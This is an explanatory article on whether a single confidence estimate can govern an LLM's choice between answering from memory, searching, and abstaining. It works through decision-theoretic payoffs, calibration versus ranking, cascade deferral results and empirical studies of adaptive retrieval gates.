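# Whether one confidence estimate can govern answering, searching and abstaining

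## What are the three decisions, and what does each depend on?

A large language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict which word or piece of a word comes next. Training leaves traces of that text in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and the model can answer many factual questions from these alone. Such an answer is called a remembered answer, or closed-book by researchers. Most current assistants can also search, which means fetching text from the web or a document collection and giving it to the model before it answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An assistant can also abstain, which means deliberately withholding an answer, for example by replying that nobody knows or that the question is based on a mistake.

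Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested this choice by giving five commercial models 400 multiple-choice questions, with and without the vendors' own search tools. Every question included a "not enough information" option. Half the questions concern widely known matters, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. The rest concern news that, as far as the researchers could tell, postdates the models' training, such as which precious metal's price in New Delhi fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams on one day in November 2025. A needless search wastes time and money, while skipping a needed one tends to produce a fluent but unsupported answer.

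Many systems choose by comparing one confidence score with a fixed cut-off. Yet the three actions depend on three different quantities.

### The three quantities

For a question q, let Y₀ equal 1 if the remembered answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let Y₁ record the same for the answer the model gives after searching.

The case for answering from memory depends on the probability that the remembered answer is correct, P(Y₀ = 1 | q). This probability is a property of the model and the question. Answer confidence is any score meant to estimate it, and the estimate may be inaccurate.

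The case for searching rests on the search gain, the change in expected correctness that a search brings:

search gain = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | q] = P(Y₀ = 0, Y₁ = 1 | q) − P(Y₀ = 1, Y₁ = 0 | q)

The first term is the chance that search makes a wrong answer right (a rescue), and the second is the chance that it makes a right answer wrong (a harm). The gain is negative when harms are more common than rescues, as *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) found for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on trivia questions. Giving the model five Wikipedia passages rescued 9.2% of its answers and harmed 15.8%, so accuracy fell from 68.2% to 61.6%.

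Answerability is whether the question has a determinate correct answer. Questions about unknown future events, questions with false premises and questions with missing details do not. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025), a collection of 20 datasets that tests whether models abstain when they should, gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg/kg. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question omits. The model could not find the weight by knowing more about medicine or by searching, so it should ask the owner.

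These quantities respond to different changes. Further training on the right facts raises the chance of a correct remembered answer. A better search index raises the search gain without changing the remembered answer. Neither change affects whether a question has an answer, which depends on its wording and the state of the world when someone asks it.

### Three meanings of "answerable"

Researchers use the word "answerable" for at least three properties, and results about one of them do not carry over to the others.

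From here on, a question is "answerable" if a determinate answer exists. Wagner (2026) uses the word this way in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* and says explicitly that it does not cover whether a particular model is competent to answer.

A different usage concerns the retrieved text. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if and only if the information in it supports some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali's train ride from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The text does not have to be true, so a page with the wrong birthplace is still sufficient for a question about a birthplace. Joren and colleagues intended this, because a running system has no answer key to check against. Evidence sufficiency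 is a clearer name for this property, but some well-known datasets label questions "unanswerable" because the supplied text is insufficient. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues), a 2025 survey of abstention research in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL), lists SQuAD 2.0, which pairs questions with irrelevant passages, and MuSiQue, whose makers removed the supporting paragraphs. A better search might well find text that answers such questions.

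In the remaining usage, "answerable" means that this model can answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) counts a question as inside a model's knowledge boundary if the model produces the correct answer when it picks the most probable token (a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit) at every step. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) is stricter and reserves "unanswerable knowledge" for what a model fails to produce under any wording of the question. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) separates knowledge that one model lacks but people have from what no human knows.

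Mixing these senses has practical consequences. Kirichenko and colleagues treat questions from FreshQA, one of their datasets, as unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the latest training cut-off among their models. That is reasonable for a model without tools, but a model that can search can find definite answers to the same questions online, so abstaining on them is an error. Even careful authors mix the senses. Wagner credits Chen and colleagues with estimating whether a question is answerable, but they estimate whether the model will answer it correctly.

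### Four everyday questions

| Question | Chance that the remembered answer is correct | Search gain | Determinate answer? | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Japan? | Near 1 | About zero | Yes | Answer from memory |
| Who was mayor of Troy, New York, in 1950? | Low | Large | Yes | Search |
| Which country will win the men's football World Cup in 2038? | None to be correct about yet | About zero | No | Abstain: nobody knows |
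| In which year did Albert Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? | Zero for any year | Zero for any year | No | Abstain: correct the premise |

Searching for the capital of Japan adds nothing and has a small chance of making the answer worse. A well-behaved model should have little confidence in any name it produces for the mayor or the future World Cup winner, but it should search only for the mayor, whose name is on record. It should abstain on the World Cup because the winner hasn't been decided. A search would return betting odds and opinion pieces, which might make a guess look better supported than it is.

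A model may confidently answer the Einstein question with "1921", which is plausible because he received the physics prize for that year, but doesn't correct the false premise. A model whose parameters hold the right fact can correct the premise without searching. If the false premise were instead that some minor official had resigned, a search might be the only way to discover that the resignation never happened. That discovery counts as search gain if the scoring gives credit for correcting a premise, but not if it gives credit only for a definite answer. Questions about future events raise a similar complication, because an event that was in the future when training ended may have happened by the time the user asks.

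*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous and retrieve information when it is missing a fact. A method that combines these two kinds of uncertainty into one number therefore cannot by itself identify the right response.

### How researchers measure confidence

There is no agreed definition of uncertainty for text-generating models. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that some researchers use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably, while others apply "confidence" only to a particular response. The difference matters for search because a score based on the question alone is available before the model writes anything, while a score for a response requires a draft.

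The simplest scores use the probabilities a model assigns to tokens as it writes. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has probability 0.36. Longer answers get lower products whatever their quality, so researchers usually average the log probabilities over the answer's length, which here corresponds to a probability of 0.6 per token. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 2 bits when four tokens share it equally.

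Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples name the same person, the score is 0.7. "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as agreement, so a variant called semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning before computing their spread. Each sample requires a separate model run.

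One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any commercial system that returns only text, but Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round numbers. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) relied on stated confidence because none of the three commercial endpoints it used returned usable token probabilities.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two further measures that are easy to confuse. P(True) is the probability the model gives to a proposed answer being true when it sees that answer with the question. P(IK), short for "I know", needs no proposed answer. It comes from an extra output trained to predict the share of the model's own sampled answers that would be correct, so a question on which 12 of 30 samples are right has a target of 0.4. P(IK) also rose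 when the prompt included relevant source material, so a system can recompute it after a search. Later researchers often skip the training. Chen and colleagues, for instance, ask a model whether it can answer accurately, yes or no, and use the probability of "yes" as their starting point.

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict some property from a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a question. It needs access to those activations, which vendors of closed models rarely give. A probe's training labels determine what it measures. Wagner trained one set of probes to predict whether the answer would be correct and another to predict whether the question had an answer.

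The search gain depends partly on what the search tool would return, and none of these scores includes that information if a system computes them before searching.

### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in either of two ways without being good in the other. Suppose a model answers five questions. It gets three right, with confidence 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, and two wrong, with confidence 0.96 and 0.90.

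AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three right and two wrong answers make six pairs, and the right answer scores higher in all but one, where it has 0.95 and the wrong answer has 0.96. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

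Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all answers given with confidence 0.7, about 70% should be right. Here the model's average confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.60, so it is badly calibrated, although it ranks answers fairly well. A score of 0.60 on every question would be calibrated because it matches the accuracy, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because every pair would be tied. Lin and colleagues use such a constant predictor to show that calibration alone does not make a score informative.

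Real systems resemble the first case. Sah and colleagues found average stated confidence of 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66 for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, against exact-match accuracy of 0.36, 0.38 and 0.23. Exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently, but this is unlikely to explain gaps of that size. Answers given with higher confidence were still generally better.

When a cut-off is tuned on past data, only the ranking of the scores matters. Dong and colleagues point out that a correction that preserves this ranking cannot change which questions fall above such a cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 0.965 accepts two answers, both right. Someone who treated the scores as actual probabilities and accepted every answer with at least 90% confidence would accept all five, two of them wrong.

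An AUROC also measures how well a particular score separates cases by a particular property. The same confidence score has one AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, another for separating questions that search helps from the rest, and a third for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A high AUROC for one of these is no evidence about the others.

### One score and one threshold

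The common method is a threshold policy, or gate, which compares one confidence score with a fixed cut-off. In work on abstention, the system withholds any answer whose score falls below the cut-off. Wagner calls this the dominant approach. In work on retrieval, the system searches when the score is low. In a plain version built by Sah and colleagues, the model gives a provisional answer and a stated confidence c₀. If c₀ is at or above a cut-off tuned beforehand for each model, the provisional answer stands; otherwise the system fetches up to five passages and asks the model again. Chen and colleagues propose using a single score, computed before any answer, to trigger retrieval, slower reasoning and abstention.

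Token probabilities come with an answer, so the recipe needs no separately trained component. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 27 established uncertainty measures with 8 methods designed to decide when to retrieve, and found that the established measures gave comparable question-answering performance with less computation. The scores are also often informative. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. However, a gate that relies on a draft answer must generate that draft even when it then searches, and the system of Sah and colleagues used 28% more tokens than searching every time.

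In the TACL survey, Wen and colleagues instead use separate functions for the question and the response. The function a(x) is the degree to which the input x can be answered, and c(x, y) is the model's confidence in its output y. They separate the two because answerability is difficult to capture through model confidence. They also add functions for whether the question and response accord with human values. The system abstains fully if any function equals 0 and answers if all equal 1. In between, a combining rule M, which the designer chooses, determines what the system does.

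The decision depends heavily on M. For example, if a question with a false premise has a = 0.1 and c = 0.95, a rule that requires both numbers to exceed 0.5 abstains, while a rule that averages them gets 0.525 and answers. Combining the two numbers carelessly can therefore lose the benefit of estimating them separately. The framework also has no function for the search gain; Wen and colleagues treat retrieval as something a system may do after it has abstained. By contrast, the router of Sah and colleagues chooses between answering and searching but never abstains.

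## When would one number be enough in principle?

Comparing three actions requires a common scale. Decision theorists use expected utility, the average payoff of an action weighted by the probabilities of its outcomes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, abstaining earns 0 and a search subtracts c points. A wrong answer then does as much harm as a right one does good when L = 1, and nine times as much when L = 9.

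### Answering or abstaining

Leave searching aside for a moment. If the remembered answer is right with probability p₀ = P(Y₀ = 1 | q), then answering earns on average

U(answer) = p₀ − L(1 − p₀) = (1 + L)p₀ − L

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better exactly when

p₀ > L / (1 + L)

The cut-off is 0.5 for L = 1 and 0.9 for L = 9. For L = 0 it is 0, and a model should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most tests of language models encourage guessing in this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". Its remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which makes t the best cut-off. (The examples in the text pair t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

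The rule is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject doubtful cases, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by Chow. If the penalty is 1 for an error and ε for a rejection, the system should reject whenever its most probable label has a probability below 1 − ε. Under the scoring above, abstaining loses 1 point relative to a right answer and an error loses 1 + L. The ratio of these losses gives ε = 1/(1 + L), so Chow's cut-off is again L/(1 + L).

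Some designers cannot say how bad abstaining is compared with making an error. They may instead want to answer as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate below a limit, or to make as few errors as possible while answering a required share of questions. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that these goals lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts a case when its expected loss is below some cut-off. The score used for this need not be a probability, as long as it puts cases in the same order as their expected losses. If the cut-off is already known, the score only has to show which side of it a case falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a rejection counts as 0.2 of an error. It is then enough to know that the probability exceeds 0.8, because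 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

Answerability does not require a separate number here, because p₀ already accounts for it. If a question has a 50% chance of resting on a false premise, and the model's answer would be right 80% of the time if the premise were true, then p₀ = 0.4. With L = 1, the model should abstain. But the score has to estimate this overall probability. If it estimated only the chance of being right when the premise is true, it would be 0.8, and the model would answer.

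Using one cut-off also requires L to be the same for every question. A confidence of 0.7 justifies answering a trivia question with L = 1 but not a question about a drug dose with L = 9. If the stakes are the same for every question, one accurate number is enough to choose between answering and abstaining.

### Adding the option to search

After a search, the system can still abstain. Let p₁(r) be the probability that the model's answer is right once it has read the results r. The best payoff at that point is (1 + L)p₁(r) − L or 0, whichever is larger. The results are unknown beforehand, so the value of searching is an average over what might come back:

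U(search) = E[max(0, (1 + L)p₁(r) − L)] − c

The system should search if this exceeds max(0, U(answer)), the best it can do without searching. The improvement over that, before subtracting the cost c, is the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this concept from 1960s decision theory to agents that can ask their users questions. The agent simulates possible replies to a question, works out the best action after each, and asks only if the average improvement exceeds the cost of bothering the user. One test mixed guessing games, with 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. At a cost of 0.01 per question, the agent scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best-tuned confidence threshold. A threshold on confidence alone doesn't account for the difference in points, which can make another question worth asking about a disease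 but not about an animal at the same level of confidence.

The option to abstain after reading can make a search worthwhile that would otherwise be a mistake. Suppose L = 1, c = 0.1 and a question has p₀ = 0.3. Half the time, a search finds a good page, which raises the probability of a right answer to 0.9, and half the time it finds junk, which lowers it to 0.1. The average probability after searching is 0.5. A system that had to answer after searching would earn 2 × 0.5 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1, so it would do better to abstain from the start. A system that can recognise the junk and abstain earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.3. Suppose a second question has the same p₀, but every search result leads to a probability of exactly 0.5. Searching then earns −0.1 even with the option to abstain. Both questions have the same answer confidence and the same average search gain, 0.2, but the system should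 search on the first and abstain on the second, because the best action also depends on the spread of possible results.

Answer confidence does put a limit on what a search can be worth. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) uses such a limit to decide when to stop reading in patent searches and systematic reviews, since one more document cannot be worth more than perfect information. Here, knowing the right answer for certain earns 1, so when the alternative is to answer from memory, a search can add at most 1 − U(answer) = (1 + L)(1 − p₀). This is no more than c once

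p₀ ≥ 1 − c / (1 + L)

With L = 1 and c = 0.1, the limit is 0.95. Above it, the system should answer from memory however good the search tool is. Low confidence alone doesn't determine whether to search or abstain, because the answer to a question with p₀ = 0.01 might be on the first page of results or nowhere.

The best-known proof that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it was published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reviews this proof and identifies a neglected forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. A coherent agent would give a misleading page little weight and keep a well-supported answer. Language models do not do this reliably, as the harms that Dong and colleagues measured in *Know Before You Fetch* show. So p₁ has to describe what a particular model does with the text, and it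 can be lower than p₀ even when searching is free.

### Four questions with two confidence scores

The following example again uses L = 1 and c = 0.1, so answering with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average. To keep the arithmetic simple, each question's probability of a right answer after searching is the same whatever the search returns. All the probabilities are exact.

- Mayor: who was mayor of a small town in 1950? The town's website has a list.
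- Founder: which of three founders thought of a company's name? Nobody wrote it down.
- River: which of two rivers is longer? Any reference work settles it.
- Namesake: where was a certain chemist born? Most search results are about a footballer with the same name.

| Question | p₀ | After searching | Answer now | Search | Abstain | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | Search |
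| Founder | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | Abstain |
| River | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | Search |
| Namesake | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | Answer |

For the river, searching scores 2 × 0.95 − 1 − 0.1 = 0.8, slightly better than the 0.7 from answering at once. For the founder, the search finds nothing, so the system abstains and has wasted 0.1 on searching.

Confidence is the same for the mayor and the founder, and the same for the river and the namesake, but in each pair the best actions differ. Better calibration would not help, because the probabilities are already exact. Choosing the best action also requires information about the search.

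Together, p₀ and the search gain g determine the best action. Searching beats answering from memory when g > c/(1 + L), which is 0.05 here. It beats abstaining when p₀ + g > (L + c)/(1 + L), which is 0.55. Answering beats abstaining when p₀ > 0.5. On a graph of p₀ against g, the boundaries are three lines that meet at p₀ = 0.5, g = 0.05 and divide the plane into one region for each action. Two of these lines depend on g, so no cut-off on p₀ alone can reproduce the regions.

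### The condition for one score to suffice

A score is enough to choose the best action if and only if all questions with the same score have the same best action. The choice between two actions depends only on the sign of the difference in their utilities, so a score that determines that sign is enough. Choosing among three actions generally requires two differences, such as U(answer) − U(abstain) and U(search) − U(abstain).

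A score that fails this test may still be useful. Suppose the four questions in the table are equally common. The best policy that always takes the same action at the same confidence searches at 0.3 and answers at 0.85, earning 0.5 per question on average. Choosing the best action for each question earns 0.55. The gap depends on how common each question is. If founder questions were nine times as common as mayor questions, searching at 0.3 would earn (0.7 − 9 × 0.1)/10 = −0.02 on average, and the best policy based on confidence would abstain on both kinds. A cut-off that works on one set of questions can therefore be wrong for another, even if the model and the search tool stay the same.

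Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied the same problem for cascades, which run a model that uses little compute first and pass some cases to one that uses more. They proved that the best rule passes a case on when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty for using the second model. Confidence in the first model's answer works just as well if ranking cases from lowest to highest confidence also ranks them from largest to smallest difference between those chances.

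One number would be enough, for example, if the second model were equally reliable on every case. Suppose a search led to the right answer 90% of the time, whatever the question. The search gain would then be 0.9 − p₀, which falls steadily as confidence rises. With the payoffs in the example, the system should search when confidence is below 0.85 and answer when it is above. It should never abstain, because searching has an expected payoff of 0.7 on every question.

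Confidence can be a poor guide to when to pass a case to a second model if that model is a specialist, excellent on some kinds of case and poor on others. The first model may be unsure about a case that the second handles even worse. Search tools are specialists in this sense, since a web index covers mayors well but has nothing on unrecorded conversations. Jitkrittum and colleagues also describe cases whose labels are so noisy that both models perform at chance. A confidence rule sends these to the second model, which does no better. They add that confidence can mislead when the data change after training.

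They note that confidence rules nevertheless often work remarkably well. This may be partly because, as they also show, a wrong decision loses only the difference in value between the two choices, after allowing for the price of the second model, so mistakes near the boundary lose little. In the table, answering the river question from memory loses only 0.1, while abstaining on the mayor question loses 0.7.

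Sah and colleagues give a similar justification for their router. In principle, the router should search when the expected gain from searching, given the question and the stated confidence, outweighs the drawbacks. A confidence threshold approximates this rule if the gain falls as confidence rises, but they neither assume nor prove that the gain always does.

Lin and colleagues distinguish ambiguous requests from missing facts. *Classification with Reject Option* similarly separates cases whose label is ambiguous from cases that resemble little or nothing in the training data.

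### Two cut-offs impose an order

Under some conditions, a system can choose among three actions using one score and two cut-offs. For instance, it can abstain at low confidence, search at moderate confidence and answer at high confidence.

In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) analyse assistants that choose among keeping silent, asking, helping and acting. They consider the case where each action's payoff is a straight line when plotted against one probability. The best action at each probability is the one whose line is highest there, so it changes only where two lines cross. As the probability rises, the best actions appear in order of increasing slope.

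Searching fits this picture if it rescues the same share of wrong answers on every kind of question. Suppose it rescues 40% of them and harms none, so that the probability of a right answer rises from p₀ to p₀ + 0.4(1 − p₀) = 0.4 + 0.6p₀. With L = 1, c = 0.1 and an answer after every search, the payoffs are:

- abstain: 0
- search: 1.2p₀ − 0.3
- answer: 2p₀ − 1

The first two lines cross at p₀ = 0.25 and the last two at 0.875. In this case, the system needs only one number and these two cut-offs to choose an action. It should abstain below 0.25, search between the two values and answer above 0.875.

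Doctors have a well-known version of this rule. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, describe how Pauker and Kassirer divided the probability of a disease into three ranges. The doctor neither tests nor treats in the lowest range, tests and follows the result in the middle one, and treats without testing in the highest. One study put the cut-offs at 8.2% and 97% for stable hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. They fell to 0.08% and 23% for unstable patients, for whom a missed case is more dangerous. The study calculated the cut-offs from the accuracy of a particular test and clinicians' decisions about hypothetical patients. The calculation uses the same accuracy for every patient, so the expected value of testing changes linearly with the probability of disease. Searches are much less uniform, because the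 chance of finding an answer varies from question to question.

When it varies, the best actions may not follow any simple order. Suppose a model has confidence 0.05 on obscure public records, 0.3 on matters that nobody recorded, 0.6 on half-remembered public facts and 0.99 on famous ones. As confidence rises, the best action changes from searching to abstaining, back to searching and then to answering, which takes three cut-offs. If some unrecorded matters also had confidence 0.05, no number of cut-offs would be enough. Tang and colleagues likewise conclude that a fixed cut-off on one probability is guaranteed to be optimal only if the added value of acting rises or falls steadily with that probability and the system accounts properly for everything else that affects the payoffs.

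### Answer confidence and other single numbers

One number is always enough in a trivial sense. Anyone who knew the best action for every question could code it as 0 for abstain, 1 for search and 2 for answer, and two cut-offs would recover the action. A model could learn to predict this number from the question, its own activations and information about the search index. The objection in the previous sections applies only to using answer confidence as this number.

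However, a learned number of this kind is tied to particular values of L and c. Suppose the cost of a search rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Searching now earns 0.55 on the mayor question, where it is still the best action, but 0.65 on the river question, where answering at once earns 0.7. Both questions had the number 1, so no change of cut-off can separate them, and the predictor has to be retrained. A system that stores the probabilities before and after searching can repeat the calculation with the new cost. A finer combined score might separate the two questions, but it would need to do so for every change in cost that the designers expect.

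*From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training shapes search behaviour, treats recognising uncertainty, deciding to retrieve and estimating whether retrieval is worth the resources it uses as connected but distinct tasks. It argues that a good search decision takes into account the expected benefit of searching and the resources required, as well as the difficulty of the question.

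### How much a search gate can gain

Even when a gate does not choose the best action for every question, it may do better than a simpler policy. One comparison is with a policy that searches for the same share of questions but picks them at random. Let the gate search for a set of questions S, and let D = Y₁ − Y₀ be 1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 otherwise. Write 1_S for a variable that is 1 if the question is in S and 0 if it is not. Then:

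Accuracy of the gate = E[Y₀] + E[1_S · D]

Accuracy of the random policy = E[Y₀] + E[1_S] · E[D]

Difference = E[1_S · D] − E[1_S] · E[D] = Cov(1_S, D)

Under the covariance identity in *Know Before You Fetch*, a gate beats random choice exactly to the extent that the questions it picks gain more from searching than the average question. In the table above, the expected gains are 0.6 for the mayor, 0 for the founder, 0.1 for the river and −0.1 for the namesake. Searching for two of the four at random gives an average accuracy of 0.65. Searching for the two with the lowest confidence, the mayor and the founder, gives 0.725. Searching for the two with the largest gains, the mayor and the river, gives 0.75. Confidence helps here because it is related to the gain, but ranking by the gain itself helps more.

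Calibration makes no difference to a tuned cut-off of this kind, but it matters when a rule compares a probability with a fixed ratio of losses, such as L/(1 + L).

The other natural comparison is with the better of two fixed policies, always searching and never searching. Let ρ⁺ be the share of questions on which searching rescues the answer and ρ⁻ the share on which it harms it. With perfect foresight, a gate would be right whenever either the remembered answer or the answer after searching was right. Its accuracy can be written in two ways:

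E[Y₀] + ρ⁺ = E[Y₁] + ρ⁻

So it beats never searching by ρ⁺ and always searching by ρ⁻. Its advantage over the better of the two is the smaller number, min(ρ⁺, ρ⁻). A system can search every time if searching rarely does harm, or never search if it rarely helps. Choosing question by question adds much only when rescues and harms are both common.

Dong and colleagues measured these rates for the model Qwen3-8B, using the same trivia questions with two sources of text:

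| Source of the five passages | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy after searching | Rescues | Harms | Most that a gate could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages | 0.541 | 0.555 | 0.147 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Small pool of passages for each question | 0.541 | 0.841 | 0.337 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

Searching the small pools is far more useful on average because they usually contain the answer. But a gate can add less there, because always searching is already within 0.037 of perfect choice. The remembered answers and the model's confidence in them are the same in both rows, so the benefit of a gate depends on the search tool as well as on the confidence score.

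A real gate will usually gain much less than the maximum. If every question had the same 14.7% chance of a rescue and 13.2% chance of a harm, nobody could tell in advance which questions to search for, and no gate would gain anything. The maximum also assumes that the system can search for every question. When it can't, a gate can gain by giving the limited searches to the questions that need them most. With a budget of half a passage per question, Dong and colleagues measured gains above min(ρ⁺, ρ⁻) in 11 of 22 settings.

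The maximum also excludes abstention. With the Wikipedia index, the model gets 31.2% of the questions wrong whether or not it searches. If L = 1 and searching carries no penalty, a perfect gate between remembering and searching would add 2 × 0.132 = 0.264 points per question over the better fixed policy, since turning an error into a right answer is worth 2 points. Abstaining on exactly the questions the model gets wrong either way would add another 0.312. For the small pools, the two gains would be 0.074 and 0.122.

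## Does low confidence in a remembered answer mean that searching will help?

A gate that searches when confidence is low works only if the search gain tends to rise as confidence falls. It's reasonable to expect this because search can fix only wrong answers and harm only right ones, and low confidence suggests that the remembered answer is wrong. But many wrong answers may stay wrong after a search, and confidence might not distinguish these from the ones that search can fix.

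### Simple scores and elaborate pipelines

*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (January 2025), the best-known evidence for such gates, compares 35 methods. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, answered 500 questions from each of six datasets with the help of a keyword search of Wikipedia. Gates that used simple uncertainty scores needed at most two model calls and one search per question. The more elaborate pipelines, some of which search repeatedly while writing or compare answers across languages and models, needed up to 80 model calls. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the best gate got 51.2% right, while the best pipeline and always searching each got 49.6%. Some pipelines did better than the gates on questions that combine several facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, for example, the best pipeline got 45.6% right and the best gate 38.4%.

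The gates needed little computation, but they captured little of the available benefit. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same model, search tool and datasets, reports the accuracy of an ideal gate. On every dataset, this gate searches for the same share of questions as the model gets wrong from memory, so it evidently searches exactly when the remembered answer is wrong. The ideal gate's accuracy minus that of never searching is therefore the share of rescues, and its accuracy minus that of always searching is the share of harms. All figures in the table are percentages of the questions in a dataset, and the last two columns compare gates with the better of always and never searching.

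| Dataset | Wrong from memory | Rescues | Harms | Most a gate could add | Added by the best gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.4 | 16.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD | 82.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA | 36.4 | 10.0 | 12.6 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.2 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 1.0 |
| HotpotQA | 71.4 | 17.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| MuSiQue | 89.4 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 5.8 | −0.2 |

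Search corrected between 22% and 29% of the wrong answers on five of the datasets and only 6% on MuSiQue. Even when a remembered answer is known to be wrong, then, a search will probably not correct it, at least with this model and search tool. The gains in the last column are also small compared with the statistical error of each accuracy figure, which is about two points on most of the datasets, and each gain comes from whichever of 27 scores did best on that dataset. On four of the six datasets, the best gate searched for at least 96% of questions, so it was nearly the same as always searching.

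The comparison also measured how well each score predicts whether the remembered answer is right. For the five leading scores, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. The scores that best predicted correctness did not always produce the most accurate gates. Across the 27 scores, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.65.

Marina and colleagues found that a gate can decide when to search about as well without any output from the model. Their gate used features of the question, such as its type and the number of page views that Wikipedia articles about its subjects receive. On each dataset, at least one group of these features worked as well as the uncertainty scores, and adding the scores to the question features brought no improvement. This is unsurprising on several datasets, because both kinds of gate searched almost every time.

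Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, reported a similar success with a gate that needs no training. The model writes 20 tokens without retrieved text, and the system searches if these show enough uncertainty, for instance if the two most likely options for a token often have similar scores. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate scored 62.2% on TriviaQA while searching for 34% of questions, and 23.0% on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, while searching for 12%. Always searching scored 57.6% and 14.6%, and never searching scored 60.8% and 20.0%. Any gate that searched rarely would therefore have beaten always searching, so the gate's margins over never searching, 1.4 and 3.0 points, are more informative.

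Search cannot explain all of these improvements. Another version of the gate, which measures disagreement among several short drafts, triggered a search on 0.6% of TriviaQA questions and raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage points. Even if every search had corrected a wrong answer, accuracy would have risen by only 0.6 points.

Wang and colleagues state the assumption behind their gate explicitly. Let U be the uncertainty score and D the change in correctness from searching, as before. They assume that some cut-off τ satisfies

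E[D | U ≤ τ] ≤ 0 and E[D | U > τ] ≥ 0

If searching, on average, does not improve accuracy when uncertainty is below the cut-off τ and does not reduce it above τ, then searching only above τ is at least as accurate as always searching or never searching. This condition is weaker than requiring the gain from searching to rise steadily with uncertainty. It can still fail, as they point out, if searching helps mainly when the model is sure and hurts when it is unsure.

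### Stated confidence in commercial models

In July 2026, Sah and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. They asked three models 3,000 questions, 500 from each of the six datasets in the table above. A gateway service identified the models as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Answers were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with the reference answer. Each model answered every question with and without search, so the researchers could calculate each question's gain from search and compare it with the confidence the model had stated beforehand.

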